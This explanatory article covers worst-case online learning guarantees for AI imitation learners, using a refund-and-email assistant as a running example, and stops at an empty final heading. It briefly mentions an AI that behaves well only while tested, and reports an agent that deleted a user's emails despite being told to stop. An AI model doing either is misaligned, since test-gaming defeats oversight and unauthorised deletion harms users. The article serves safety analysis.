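# What worst-case online learning guarantees can certify about an AI that imitates humans

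## Background: learning from a person one decision at a time

In imitation learning, a system (the imitator) learns to make decisions by copying how a person (the demonstrator) makes them. Online learning is a branch of learning theory about learners that receive one case at a time, commit to an answer, and are sometimes told the right answer afterwards. Many of its theorems hold for every sequence of cases, including one that an opponent picks to make the learner fail.

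Some researchers who worry about advanced AI want to combine imitation learning with worst-case online learning guarantees. If the demonstrator is trustworthy, a proof that the imitator departs from what that person would do only a limited number of times, whatever happens, would be a kind of safety certificate. How much assurance it gives depends on the conditions under which the proof holds.

### The protocol

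Take an assistant that handles a company's email. Until now one employee answered the messages, and that employee is the demonstrator. Each round then has three steps:

1. An input arrives: a message, together with the earlier thread and the customer's records.
2. The imitator acts, abstains or queries. To act is to send a reply or approve a refund. To abstain is to decline to decide, whether or not a person then steps in. To query is to request that the demonstrator make this decision.
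3. Feedback may follow.

Theories differ most in the third step. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), an early and still standard reference, the learner finds out after every response whether it was correct. If there are only two possible responses, a learner told that it was wrong can infer the right one, but it can't do so when the response is a paragraph of English. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies learners that see the right answer even after abstaining, and "censored" learners that see it only after making a prediction. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner gets feedback only from queries. This is the closest of these settings to office life, where the assistant learns what the employee would have written only if someone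 asks the employee.

Most of the basic theory concerns yes-or-no decisions, so suppose the assistant only has to approve or refuse refund requests. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A decision is right if it matches what the demonstrator would have done, so if the employee is too generous with refunds, a perfect imitator is too.

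### Training, deployment, and learning that does not stop

Most machine learning systems learn during a training phase and are then put to use in a deployment phase. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, notes that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model every few months. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company updates it throughout the day based on which suggestions people accepted. Cursor also produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Learning during deployment is therefore already done in industry, although these models learn from users' reactions rather than by copying a demonstrator.

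Separating training from deployment works well if the messages after launch resemble the messages before it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that the separation makes less sense when the learner's outputs change what it sees next. For example, suppose the employee always answered complaints promptly and plainly, so the archive contains few cases where a customer had to write three times. The imitator sends one slightly evasive reply, and the customer writes back, angrier. The archive has few examples of angry second emails, so the imitator's next reply is worse, and the customer's third email is even less like those in the archive. The imitator's own small error has caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it later encounters.

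Much of the formal work on imitation avoids this by assuming repeated episodes that restart from scratch. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative writing to potential clients, where nobody can restart the relationship and no simulation could anticipate what the clients will need. Their imitator never stops learning, so a demonstrator has to remain available, though the chance of a query falls over time.

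### The halving algorithm

A proof about the imitator needs some limit on what the demonstrator might do. Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in their lecture notes *Online Learning* that the problem is hopeless without one, because the right answer could always be the opposite of what the learner predicts. The usual limit is a set of candidate models that the learner considers, called the hypothesis class. Each candidate model is one hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, such as "approves any refund under 40 euros". Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains an exact model of the demonstrator. The adversary chooses the inputs, as harmfully as the rules allow. A mistake bound is a limit on how many wrong predictions the learner can ever make.

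Suppose the class contains 1,024 deterministic candidate models, one of which is exactly right. A careless learner could pick any candidate that fits the record so far and follow it until it errs. Each mistake eliminates at least one candidate, so this method guarantees only that the learner makes at most 1,023 mistakes.

The halving algorithm takes a vote instead. For each message, every surviving candidate votes to approve or refuse, and the imitator follows the majority. When the right answer arrives, the algorithm strikes out every candidate that voted wrongly. If the majority was wrong, at least half of the survivors go. After $M$ mistakes at most $1024 \cdot 2^{-M}$ candidates remain, and the true one always remains, so

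$$1 \le 1024 \cdot 2^{-M}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad M \le \log_2 1024 = 10.$$

The learner therefore makes at most ten mistakes, whether it sees a hundred messages or a hundred million, and in any order. The proof uses no probability, and it still holds if an adversary sees every decision before writing the next message.

Ten mistakes is the maximum for a class of 1,024 candidates, and some classes of that size lead to far fewer. In an example adapted from Littlestone, each candidate approves refunds for a different one of 1,024 customers and refuses everyone else. The majority vote is to refuse every request until the customer whose refunds should be approved writes in. Wrongly refusing that customer is the only mistake, because it identifies the correct candidate.

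The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone remarks, an adversary can repeat one instance as often as it likes before presenting instances the learner cannot yet handle. A company whose assistant has gone a year without error may still see all ten mistakes the bound allows.

### When no candidate is exactly right: regret

Halving is also brittle. If a tired employee once refuses a refund that the true candidate would approve, the algorithm deletes the true candidate for good. For demonstrators who fit no candidate perfectly, theorists bound regret instead, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison policy. Over $T$ rounds, with inputs $x_t$, right answers $y_t$, predictions $\hat y_t$ and loss $\ell$, the textbook version compares the learner with the best candidate $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$:

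$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\hat y_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal F} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f(x_t), y_t).$$

Suppose the assistant decides 60 of 1,000 requests wrongly, and the best candidate would have decided 45 of the 1,000 wrongly. The assistant's regret is 15 against that candidate and 60 against the demonstrator, whose decisions define the right answer. The two figures agree only under realizability, which means that some candidate always decides as the demonstrator does. A small regret therefore means little unless the reader knows whose errors were subtracted.

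The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means the average regret per round goes to zero as $T$ grows. The total may still grow without limit. For example, regret of $\sqrt T$ is 100 over 10,000 messages and 1,000 over a million.

Plaut and colleagues also note in a footnote that the standard model lets the inputs depend on what the learner did earlier, but compares the learner and the comparison policy on the same sequence of inputs. Once the evasive reply has angered the customer, the formula compares how the assistant and the comparison policy each handle the customer's angry letter. It does not penalize the assistant for causing the letter, which the customer would never have written if the employee had replied instead.

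### Thresholds, and two measures of a class

Many natural hypothesis classes are infinite, and counting candidates doesn't help with these. The standard example is the class of threshold functions, which is also about the simplest class there is. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the order price that a customer wants back. Each candidate approves the request when $x$ is at most some cutoff, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

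If requests arrive independently from one fixed distribution, thresholds are easy to learn. Suppose the imitator approves only requests no larger than the largest it has already seen the demonstrator approve. It errs in round $t$ only if the new request is the largest so far among those the demonstrator would approve. Each of the $t$ requests is equally likely to be that largest one, so the chance of a mistake in round $t$ is at most $1/t$. The expected number of mistakes over 10,000 requests is therefore at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{10000}$, or about 9.8.

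Sutherland and Hu describe an attack by an adversary who chooses the requests. The adversary opens with $x = 0.5$, and whatever the imitator answers, the other answer is correct. If the correct answer was "approve", the cutoff lies at or above 0.5 and the next request is 0.75. If it was "refuse", the next request is 0.25. The adversary keeps bisecting the gap in which the cutoff could still lie, and the gap never closes, so 10,000 messages bring 10,000 mistakes. Realizability holds throughout, because some cutoff always fits all the correct answers so far. An imitator that flips coins is still wrong about half the time.

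The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single request can be approved or refused depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff refuses 0.3 and approves 0.6. A class is learnable from independent random samples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

The Littlestone dimension allows each input to depend on the answers before it. It uses trees with an input at every fork, one branch for "approve" and one for "refuse". The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path agrees with some candidate. An adversary can force a mistake at each fork on the way down such a tree, and Littlestone gave an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than the dimension. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because bisection can build a tree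 of any depth.

Refunds come in whole cents, so on a finite grid of cutoffs the worst-case number of mistakes is finite. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) studies thresholds over $2^d$ points, where halving makes at most $d$ mistakes. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, as in the earlier example, that means ten bisections and at most ten mistakes. Even the finest cutoffs that an ordinary 64-bit number can express would allow only about 62 mistakes.

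Rounding helps much less with big models. The mistake bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the number of bits needed to specify one. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the bound is 16 billion mistakes. Nobody could run the algorithm that guarantees this bound, because it takes a majority vote over every possible setting of the weights.

Without realizability, the guarantee weakens even for small classes. The best worst-case regret is then about $\sqrt{T \cdot \mathrm{Ldim}}$, where $T$ is the number of messages and Ldim is the Littlestone dimension (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021, *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*). With Ldim at 10 and 10,000 messages, the bound goes from ten mistakes to a regret of roughly 316, before constants and logarithmic factors.

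### Smoothed inputs: the case between

The bisecting adversary must choose each input exactly. Smoothed analysis limits this precision by having the adversary choose a probability distribution each round, from which the input is drawn at random. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives no set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability that a fixed base distribution gives it. At $\sigma = 1$ every input is an independent draw from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the constraint on the adversary disappears.

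With a uniform base and $\sigma = 0.01$, an adversary can still steer requests towards the undecided gap while the gap is wide. Once the gap has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of the interval, the request in each round has at most a 1% chance of landing in it.

That is enough to make VC dimension the relevant measure again. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a regret bound of about

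$$\sqrt{T d \ln(1/\sigma)} + d \ln(T/\sigma),$$

even when the adversary is adaptive, meaning that it reacts to everything so far. (An oblivious adversary fixes its plan in advance.) For thresholds with $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 messages, this comes to about 230, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Their base distribution is uniform, but a company does not know the base distribution of its mail. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does not need to know the base distribution, σ or $T$. Each round, it adds random noise to the record of past losses and runs one optimisation to pick the candidate that then scores best. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, which for the same figures is 1,000, or one message in ten. Over a million messages, the rate falls to one in a hundred.

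*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves that a generalized form of smoothness in the inputs is necessary and sufficient for all classes of finite VC dimension to be learnable online.

Email from ordinary customers is probably diffuse enough to count as smooth, but a fraudster who tries one exact wording after another until a refund goes through is much more like the bisecting adversary.

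### Why people who worry about AI want worst-case guarantees

The usual evidence that a system is safe is that it passed its tests. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 test messages without a serious failure. A system that fails on 0.3% of messages would still pass this test about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 30 times in 10,000 real messages. This calculation applies only if the real messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about red teams, people who deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. A red team may find nothing even though its search process had a small chance of finding a catastrophe.

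An incident from February 2026 shows how ordinary the difference between test and real inputs can be. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages and continued while she told it to stop. By Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the agent's working record, and her instruction to wait was lost. OpenClaw is not an imitation learner, and no theorem here would have covered it. But inbox size was a property of the input that her tests had not varied.

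A guarantee over all sequences holds even if nobody thought of the large inbox beforehand. It also covers inputs from people who want the system to fail and inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. The guarantee matters even more for a system capable of behaving well only while being tested, because good test results would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

Worst-case analysis has often been too pessimistic in some other fields, though. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimisation problems that is always fast in practice but exponentially slow on contrived inputs. Anyone who judged it by its worst case would have rejected an excellent tool. A worst-case count of mistakes can also be too lenient, because it treats all mistakes alike. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or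 not, that no single mistake is too harmful. If a guarantee permits ten mistakes, all ten might be wrong refunds, which are a nuisance, but one might be a transfer of the company's savings to a stranger.

So the word "guarantee" settles little until one has put four questions to it:

- What is counted? It may be wrong decisions, total loss, queries, abstentions or the chance of a disaster, and a bound on one can leave another free to grow.
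- Compared with whom? The halving bound measures the imitator against the demonstrator, while textbook regret measures it against the best candidate in the class, which may itself be a poor likeness.
- Against which adversary? Thresholds cost about ten expected mistakes in 10,000 random messages and 10,000 when an adversary picks each message exactly.
- Under which assumptions? Halving needs a finite class, a demonstrator who never deviates from one of its members, and the right answer after every decision. Rounding to whole cents makes the class of cutoffs finite, but an office can promise neither the consistent demonstrator nor the constant feedback.

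## Regret bounds: limiting an imitator's total error

A regret bound for a system like the email assistant must account for the assistant's effect on its own inbox, which the standard regret formula ignores.

### How copying compounds errors

The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recordings of a demonstrator to predict the demonstrator's decision in each situation, and then acts on its own predictions. Suppose the demonstrator is an employee who handles customer disputes. Each dispute is an episode of $H = 100$ replies, and a wrong reply incurs a loss of at most 1. On the employee's own correspondence, the clone's decisions differ from the employee's at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If its errors did not affect the rest of the dispute, the clone would send an average of $H\varepsilon = 0.1$ wrong replies per dispute.

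Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can instead grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, which is 10 here. The chance that the clone departs from the employee's decisions at least once during a dispute is at most $H\varepsilon$, or 10%. After that, the letters may be unlike any in the archive, and the clone may get every remaining reply wrong, for a total error of at most $H = 100$. A 10% chance of an error of 100 gives an expected error of 10.

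A clone can be exactly that bad, because ε is an average over the episode and all of the error may fall on the opening reply. A clone that gets the opening reply wrong in one episode out of ten, and never recovers, still differs from the employee's records only once per thousand replies. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a milder case, in which a slip persists until a second slip reverses it. For the same figures, its formula gives 4.7 mistakes per episode.

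### DAgger: labels for the situations the imitator reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator handling some episodes, and train a first imitator on the records.
2. Let the current imitator handle new episodes, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right decision would have been in each of those situations.
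4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and retrain on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever imitator does best on a validation test.

The employee therefore answers the angry second and third letters that the assistant provoked. The demonstrator can also make some of the decisions in early iterations, so that a poor first imitator does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

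The group tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human demonstrator and a track that floats in space. More laps of demonstration did not improve cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed a recovery from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per iteration, about 1,000 situations, and after 15 iterations its driver never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Cloned players often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the program's demonstrations. DAgger's players encountered this position during training and learned how to get out of it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models.

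The proof treats each iteration as one round of online learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the imitator in iteration $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of any candidate $\pi$ on the situations that $\pi_i$ reached. Each imitator thus shapes the test it has to pass, which would upset an ordinary statistical argument. A learner with sublinear regret, also called a no-regret learner, can cope with this because its guarantee holds for any sequence of loss functions. After $K$ iterations,

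$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_K}\;+\;\gamma_K ,$$

where $\gamma_K$ is the average regret. The left side is the average error of the successive imitators, each on its own situations. At least one of them does no worse than this average, so its error rate on the situations it brings about is at most $\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K$.

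The cost of an imitator's errors depends on how much damage each one does, since one bad reply can spoil a whole dispute. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong decision can add to the cost of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. An imitator with error rate ε in the situations its own decisions lead to then costs at most $uH\varepsilon$ more than the demonstrator. If an apology always repairs the damage within five messages, $u$ is 5 and the extra cost is at most 0.5 per dispute. If the only cost is disagreement with the demonstrator, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is at most the hoped-for 0.1. But if one wrong reply can lose the customer for good, $u$ is 100 and the bound is back at 10. The extra cost grows only linearly with $H$ when the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes at a cost that does not grow with $H$.

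These comparisons also use the same ε for both methods, which favours DAgger. Cloning's ε is an error rate on the employee's own correspondence, while DAgger's ε is the error rate of the best single candidate on everything the successive imitators encountered, including the angry letters. If no candidate answers those letters well, DAgger's ε may be far above 0.001.

### Hedge

DAgger needs a no-regret learner. Ross and colleagues retrain on all the data collected so far, a method that has low regret if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). For a finite list of $N$ candidate models and any loss between 0 and 1, the standard choice is Hedge, also called exponential weights.

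Every candidate starts with weight 1. In each round, Hedge picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. The demonstrator's decision then reveals each candidate's loss, and Hedge multiplies that candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\cdot\,\text{loss}}$, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The adversary may know all the weights and all past picks, but not the current pick.

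The proof, in outline the one in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), tracks the total weight. Write $L$ for Hedge's expected total loss over $T$ rounds and $L^*$ for the loss of the best candidate. Whenever Hedge expects to lose a lot, candidates with much of the weight are losing, so the total weight shrinks. After $T$ rounds it is at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/2}$. It is also at least the best candidate's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms gives

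$$L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

Another textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), sets $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which turns the right side into $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$.

With 1,024 candidates and 10,000 refund requests, η is about 0.037 and the regret is at most 372. If the best candidate would decide 450 requests wrongly, Hedge is expected to decide at most 822 wrongly. Over a million requests, the regret bound rises to 3,723 but falls from 3.7% to 0.37% of requests. One mistake reduces a candidate's weight by less than 4%, so a tired employee's stray refusal does little harm, unlike in halving.

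A better algorithm would not improve these figures much, because, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes, no algorithm improves on the rate $\sqrt{T\log N}$ in the worst case. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, $\ln N$ is about 11 billion, and the bound allows a mistake on every message until $T$ passes 22 billion.

### Foster, Block and Misra: counting episodes instead of steps

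For more than a decade, the contrast between $H^2$ and $H$ was the standard theoretical reason for having demonstrators label the situations the imitator itself reached. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than the old analysis suggested.

The key step is to count whole episodes. In the simplest case, there are 1,024 deterministic candidates, one of which is exactly right, and 1,000 recorded disputes. A wrong candidate that would depart from the employee at some point in at least 1% of disputes has at most a $0.99^{1000}$ chance, or about 0.00004, of matching all 1,000 records. Even with 1,023 such candidates, the chance that any of them matches every record is below 5%. So with probability above 95%, a clone that fits all the records departs from the employee in fewer than 1% of disputes. It handles the rest exactly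 as the employee would, so its average extra cost is below 1% of the most a dispute can cost, or below 1 when $H = 100$.

The old analysis starts with the error per step, ε. If the clone's errors on the employee's records cluster, so that it gets every reply wrong in 1% of the disputes and none wrong in the rest, then ε is 0.01. Multiplying ε by 100 steps gives a 100% chance of a departure, when the true chance is 1%.

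The general theorem concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models. It charges the imitator $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's decision. For a deterministic demonstrator whose exact model is among the $N$ candidates, and $n$ recorded episodes, the clone's expected reward per episode falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

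$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can bring, and $H$ does not appear. With 1,024 candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is $0.085R$. If all that matters is whether the dispute ends well, $R$ is 1 and the bound is 0.085 for disputes of ten messages or a thousand. If each of 100 replies can earn up to 1, $R$ is 100 and the bound is 8.5, which grows linearly with $H$.

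The group also proved that no method, interactive or not, can beat a rate of order $H/n$ for all hypothesis classes when each step earns a reward, even if $u$ is only 1. In their experiments, longer episodes did not significantly raise the regret of a simulated walking robot or a player of the Atari game BeamRider. Regret did rise with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex model.

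Several of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet when the demonstrator is human. The imitator must use one model for every step, because a separate model for each step would bring back the $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can also grow with $H^2$, whatever the method, if the demonstrator's choices vary at random. An employee might, for example, answer the same complaint differently on Monday and Friday. The guarantee is also statistical, so it requires new disputes to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones and does not cover complaints chosen by an adversary.

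### What happens when the conditions fail

Realizability is the least believable assumption for a human demonstrator, since nobody expects a list of candidates to contain an exact model of a person. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens without it. They measured the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole episodes, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the best candidate is at distance 0.0001 from the demonstrator, cloning with log loss can return one at a distance of order $H$ times that, where $H$ is the episode length. This is about 0.01 for a text of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and about 1 for 10,000 tokens, which is too far from the demonstrator to be useful.

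They also proved that every training objective that sums a loss over steps, including those of interactive methods, has this weakness in the worst case. A different estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute. So the horizon-free bound for cloning does not apply to an imperfect model of a person unless the model is close in some stronger sense.

A clone also can't be expected to match the demonstrator exactly when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic clone can suffer errors that grow exponentially with $H$, even if the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances in the system die out by themselves. The clone is trained without knowledge of how the system responds, so the corrections it copies may destabilise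 the system. Clones can avoid this exponential growth if they commit to several actions at a time or are trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. Rounding the actions to a finite set introduces a different error, which *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows would remain however much data the learner had.

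The strongest argument for interaction now comes from demonstrators who slip. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that at each step the demonstrator makes the intended decision with probability $1-q$ and otherwise does something else. The imitator has to match the intended decisions. If the employee slips on 5% of replies, only one in 169 disputes of 100 replies contains no slip. If a slip permanently changes the course of a dispute, almost no records show the late stages of a dispute without slips. In the worst case, the number of episodes that cloning needs grows by a factor of about $(1-q)^{-(H+2)}$. For 100-reply disputes, that factor is 187 at a slip rate of 5% and nearly 8 billion at 20%.

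With interaction, the number of episodes needed no longer grows exponentially. Once an imitator has learned the early steps, it reaches the late ones in every episode it runs, and the employee can label them. The group's algorithm, NAIL, applies exponential weights to these labels and needs a number of episodes that grows only as $H^2$. The group tested a practical variant on adding 31 numbers modulo 7. The demonstrator was a language model that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and produced only noise after its first error. The variant reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and the usual interactive methods learned nothing from more than a million interactions.

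NAIL requires information about how often the demonstrator slips and what the slips look like. A second algorithm doesn't need this information if the demonstrator always intends the same decision in the same situation and the slips are neither too frequent nor concentrated on one wrong alternative. Consistent errors don't count as slips in this sense, so if an employee is reliably too generous on Fridays, the imitator will learn to be too generous on Fridays.

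### Paying for labels

Basic DAgger asks the demonstrator to label every situation the imitator reaches, so a thousand practice disputes of 100 letters each would require 100,000 answers. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures cost per label instead of per episode. Its DAgger variant, STAGGER, runs an episode, asks about one randomly chosen situation from it, and updates by exponential weights. For a deterministic demonstrator in the hypothesis class, STAGGER's guarantee is better than cloning's as long as an interactive label costs less than about $R/u$ times as much as a recorded decision. With $R = 100$ and $u = 5$, interrupting the employee gives the better guarantee as long as one answer costs less than about 20 decisions from the archive. In simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, STAGGER often matched cloning with half as many labels.

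Another way to reduce queries is to ask the demonstrator only when the answer might change the decision, which is called selective sampling. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, SAGE, that predicts how likely the demonstrator is to choose each option. For each input, SAGE calculates how far its prediction could be from that of any other candidate predictor that fits the answers received so far. It acts without asking if the leading option is ahead of the runner-up by more than this uncertainty could account for, and queries the demonstrator otherwise.

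The bounds depend on the demonstrator's margin, the gap in probability between the demonstrator's most likely and second most likely decision. Let $T_m$ be the number of inputs on which that gap is at most $m$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, for $N$ candidates,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim m\,T_m + \frac{\ln N}{m}, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim T_m + \frac{E\,\ln N}{m^2}.$$

$E$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at each new input, some candidates that agreed on all the earlier ones can still disagree. The comparison policy always takes the demonstrator's most likely decision.

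Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, $E$ is 10, and the employee's preferred decision always leads by more than 40 percentage points. The regret bound is then about 17 and the query bound about 430, whether 10,000 requests arrive or a million. If 500 requests are closer calls than that, they could add as many as 200 to the regret and 500 to the queries. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs, but they require the demonstrator's answers to follow one of the candidates. For some classes, $E$ is so large that the learner would query constantly. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a similar regret bound must, in the worst case, make a number of queries that depends on a closely related measure of the class.

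The guarantee for RAVIOLI, the version for multi-step tasks, depends only on close calls along the path the demonstrator would have taken, so it does not weaken if the assistant reaches confusing situations elsewhere. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, RAVIOLI performed as well as methods that always query the demonstrator, with far fewer queries.

### Size, timing and restarts

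Regret bounds require a maximum loss per decision, and they grow in proportion to it. If the assistant can lose at most 40 euros on a request, Hedge's bound of 372 times that maximum over 10,000 requests comes to about 15,000 euros. If it can also empty an account holding a million euros, the bound rises to 372 million euros. Restricting what the assistant can do therefore improves the guarantee far more than a better learning algorithm could, and the bounds suit work in which each error can lose only a small amount.

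The regret bound also leaves open when the errors occur. Suppose that 1,023 of Hedge's 1,024 candidates match the employee for 9,000 requests and then all start giving the same wrong answer, while the last candidate is always right. All 1,024 have equal weight when the errors begin, so at a learning rate of 0.037, Hedge remains more likely to be wrong than right for the next 186 requests in a row. These errors are well within its regret bound. The halving algorithm would have deleted all 1,023 after one mistake.

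The guarantees for DAgger and cloning also assume episodes that end and restart. The kart could fall off the track during training because the game put it back at the center. An assistant that trains on live customers makes its early mistakes on people who may not write again. If nothing restarts, $H$ is the length of the whole deployment. With 10,000 messages and ε = 0.001, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 100,000, ten times the number of messages.

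## Using a regret bound where single errors do little harm

A regret bound can be useful even for an assistant that never restarts, if no single decision does much lasting damage. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a setting in 2021 and called it low-stakes. He wanted a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend, in which a bounded number of bad decisions would be acceptable.

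### The low-stakes setting

Suppose the email assistant makes $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one of them can lower total utility if an aligned system makes every later decision. Let $k$ be the number of decisions the assistant makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of a given one. Christiano aims for the assistant's total utility to be at most $O(\rho k\sqrt T)$ below an aligned system's.

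The stakes are low if $\rho k$, roughly the damage the assistant can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with the total value at stake. If the worst decision costs 100 euros and $k$ is 1,000, then $\rho k$ is 100,000 euros, which a large retailer could absorb but a corner shop could not. The condition depends more on the job than on the AI system, so a company can meet it by capping refunds, delaying payments or retraining more often, without knowing what the assistant has learned.

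To get from single decisions to a total, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the assistant gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system takes over from step $t+1$. Write $y_t$ for the assistant's actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. "The assistant acts at step $t$, then the aligned system takes over" describes the same course of events as "the aligned system acts at step $t+1$ and continues", so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the assistant's total shortfall is

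$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

Each term on the right is the loss from one decision, at most $\rho$, in a situation the assistant actually reached. Online learning can bound such a sum. Unlike textbook regret, this sum also includes the loss the assistant causes when its replies provoke angry letters.

Distribution shift then needs no separate treatment, because an online regret bound holds for any sequence of inputs. Suppose the company starts selling in a new country and the assistant mishandles the unfamiliar complaints. Each error does harm of at most $\rho$, the developers retrain on the new messages, and the bound limits the total harm from all such periods of adjustment, even if nobody foresaw the new complaints. Christiano concluded that the main problem left in a low-stakes setting is finding the right training objective.

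### How much damage the bound allows

The expression $\rho k \sqrt T$ leaves out a constant factor. If that constant is 1, $\rho$ is 100 euros, $k$ is 1,000 and $T$ is 100 million messages, the allowance is $100 \times 1{,}000 \times 10{,}000$, or 1 billion euros. An assistant that made the worst possible decision every time would cost $\rho T$, or 10 billion euros, so the guarantee rules out only amounts between 1 billion and 10 billion euros.

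A bound of one billion euros allows 10 million worst-case errors, and they may come in a row. If a company handles 10 million messages a year, every decision for a whole year could be the worst possible one and the bound would still hold. For the first $k^2$ decisions, here a million, the bound is no better than the trivial limit.

Retraining more often, so that $k = 10$, reduces the allowance to 10 million euros, or 100,000 worst-case errors. The allowance also grows faster with $k$ than it has to wherever a $\sqrt T$ bound is provable. If $k$ copies of the learner take turns, each copy has the feedback on its last decision before it makes its next one. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions and has regret of about $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so together they have regret of about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. With $k = 1{,}000$, as in the example, this is 32 million euros, or about 316,000 worst-case errors.

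Whether a company can tolerate such figures depends on whether $\rho$ stays at 100 euros throughout. The definition requires it to hold after any history, including one in which the assistant has already made a hundred thousand bad decisions. By then, a company that could once easily absorb a wrongful refund may be so close to bankruptcy that the next one could put it out of business.

### What the argument takes for granted

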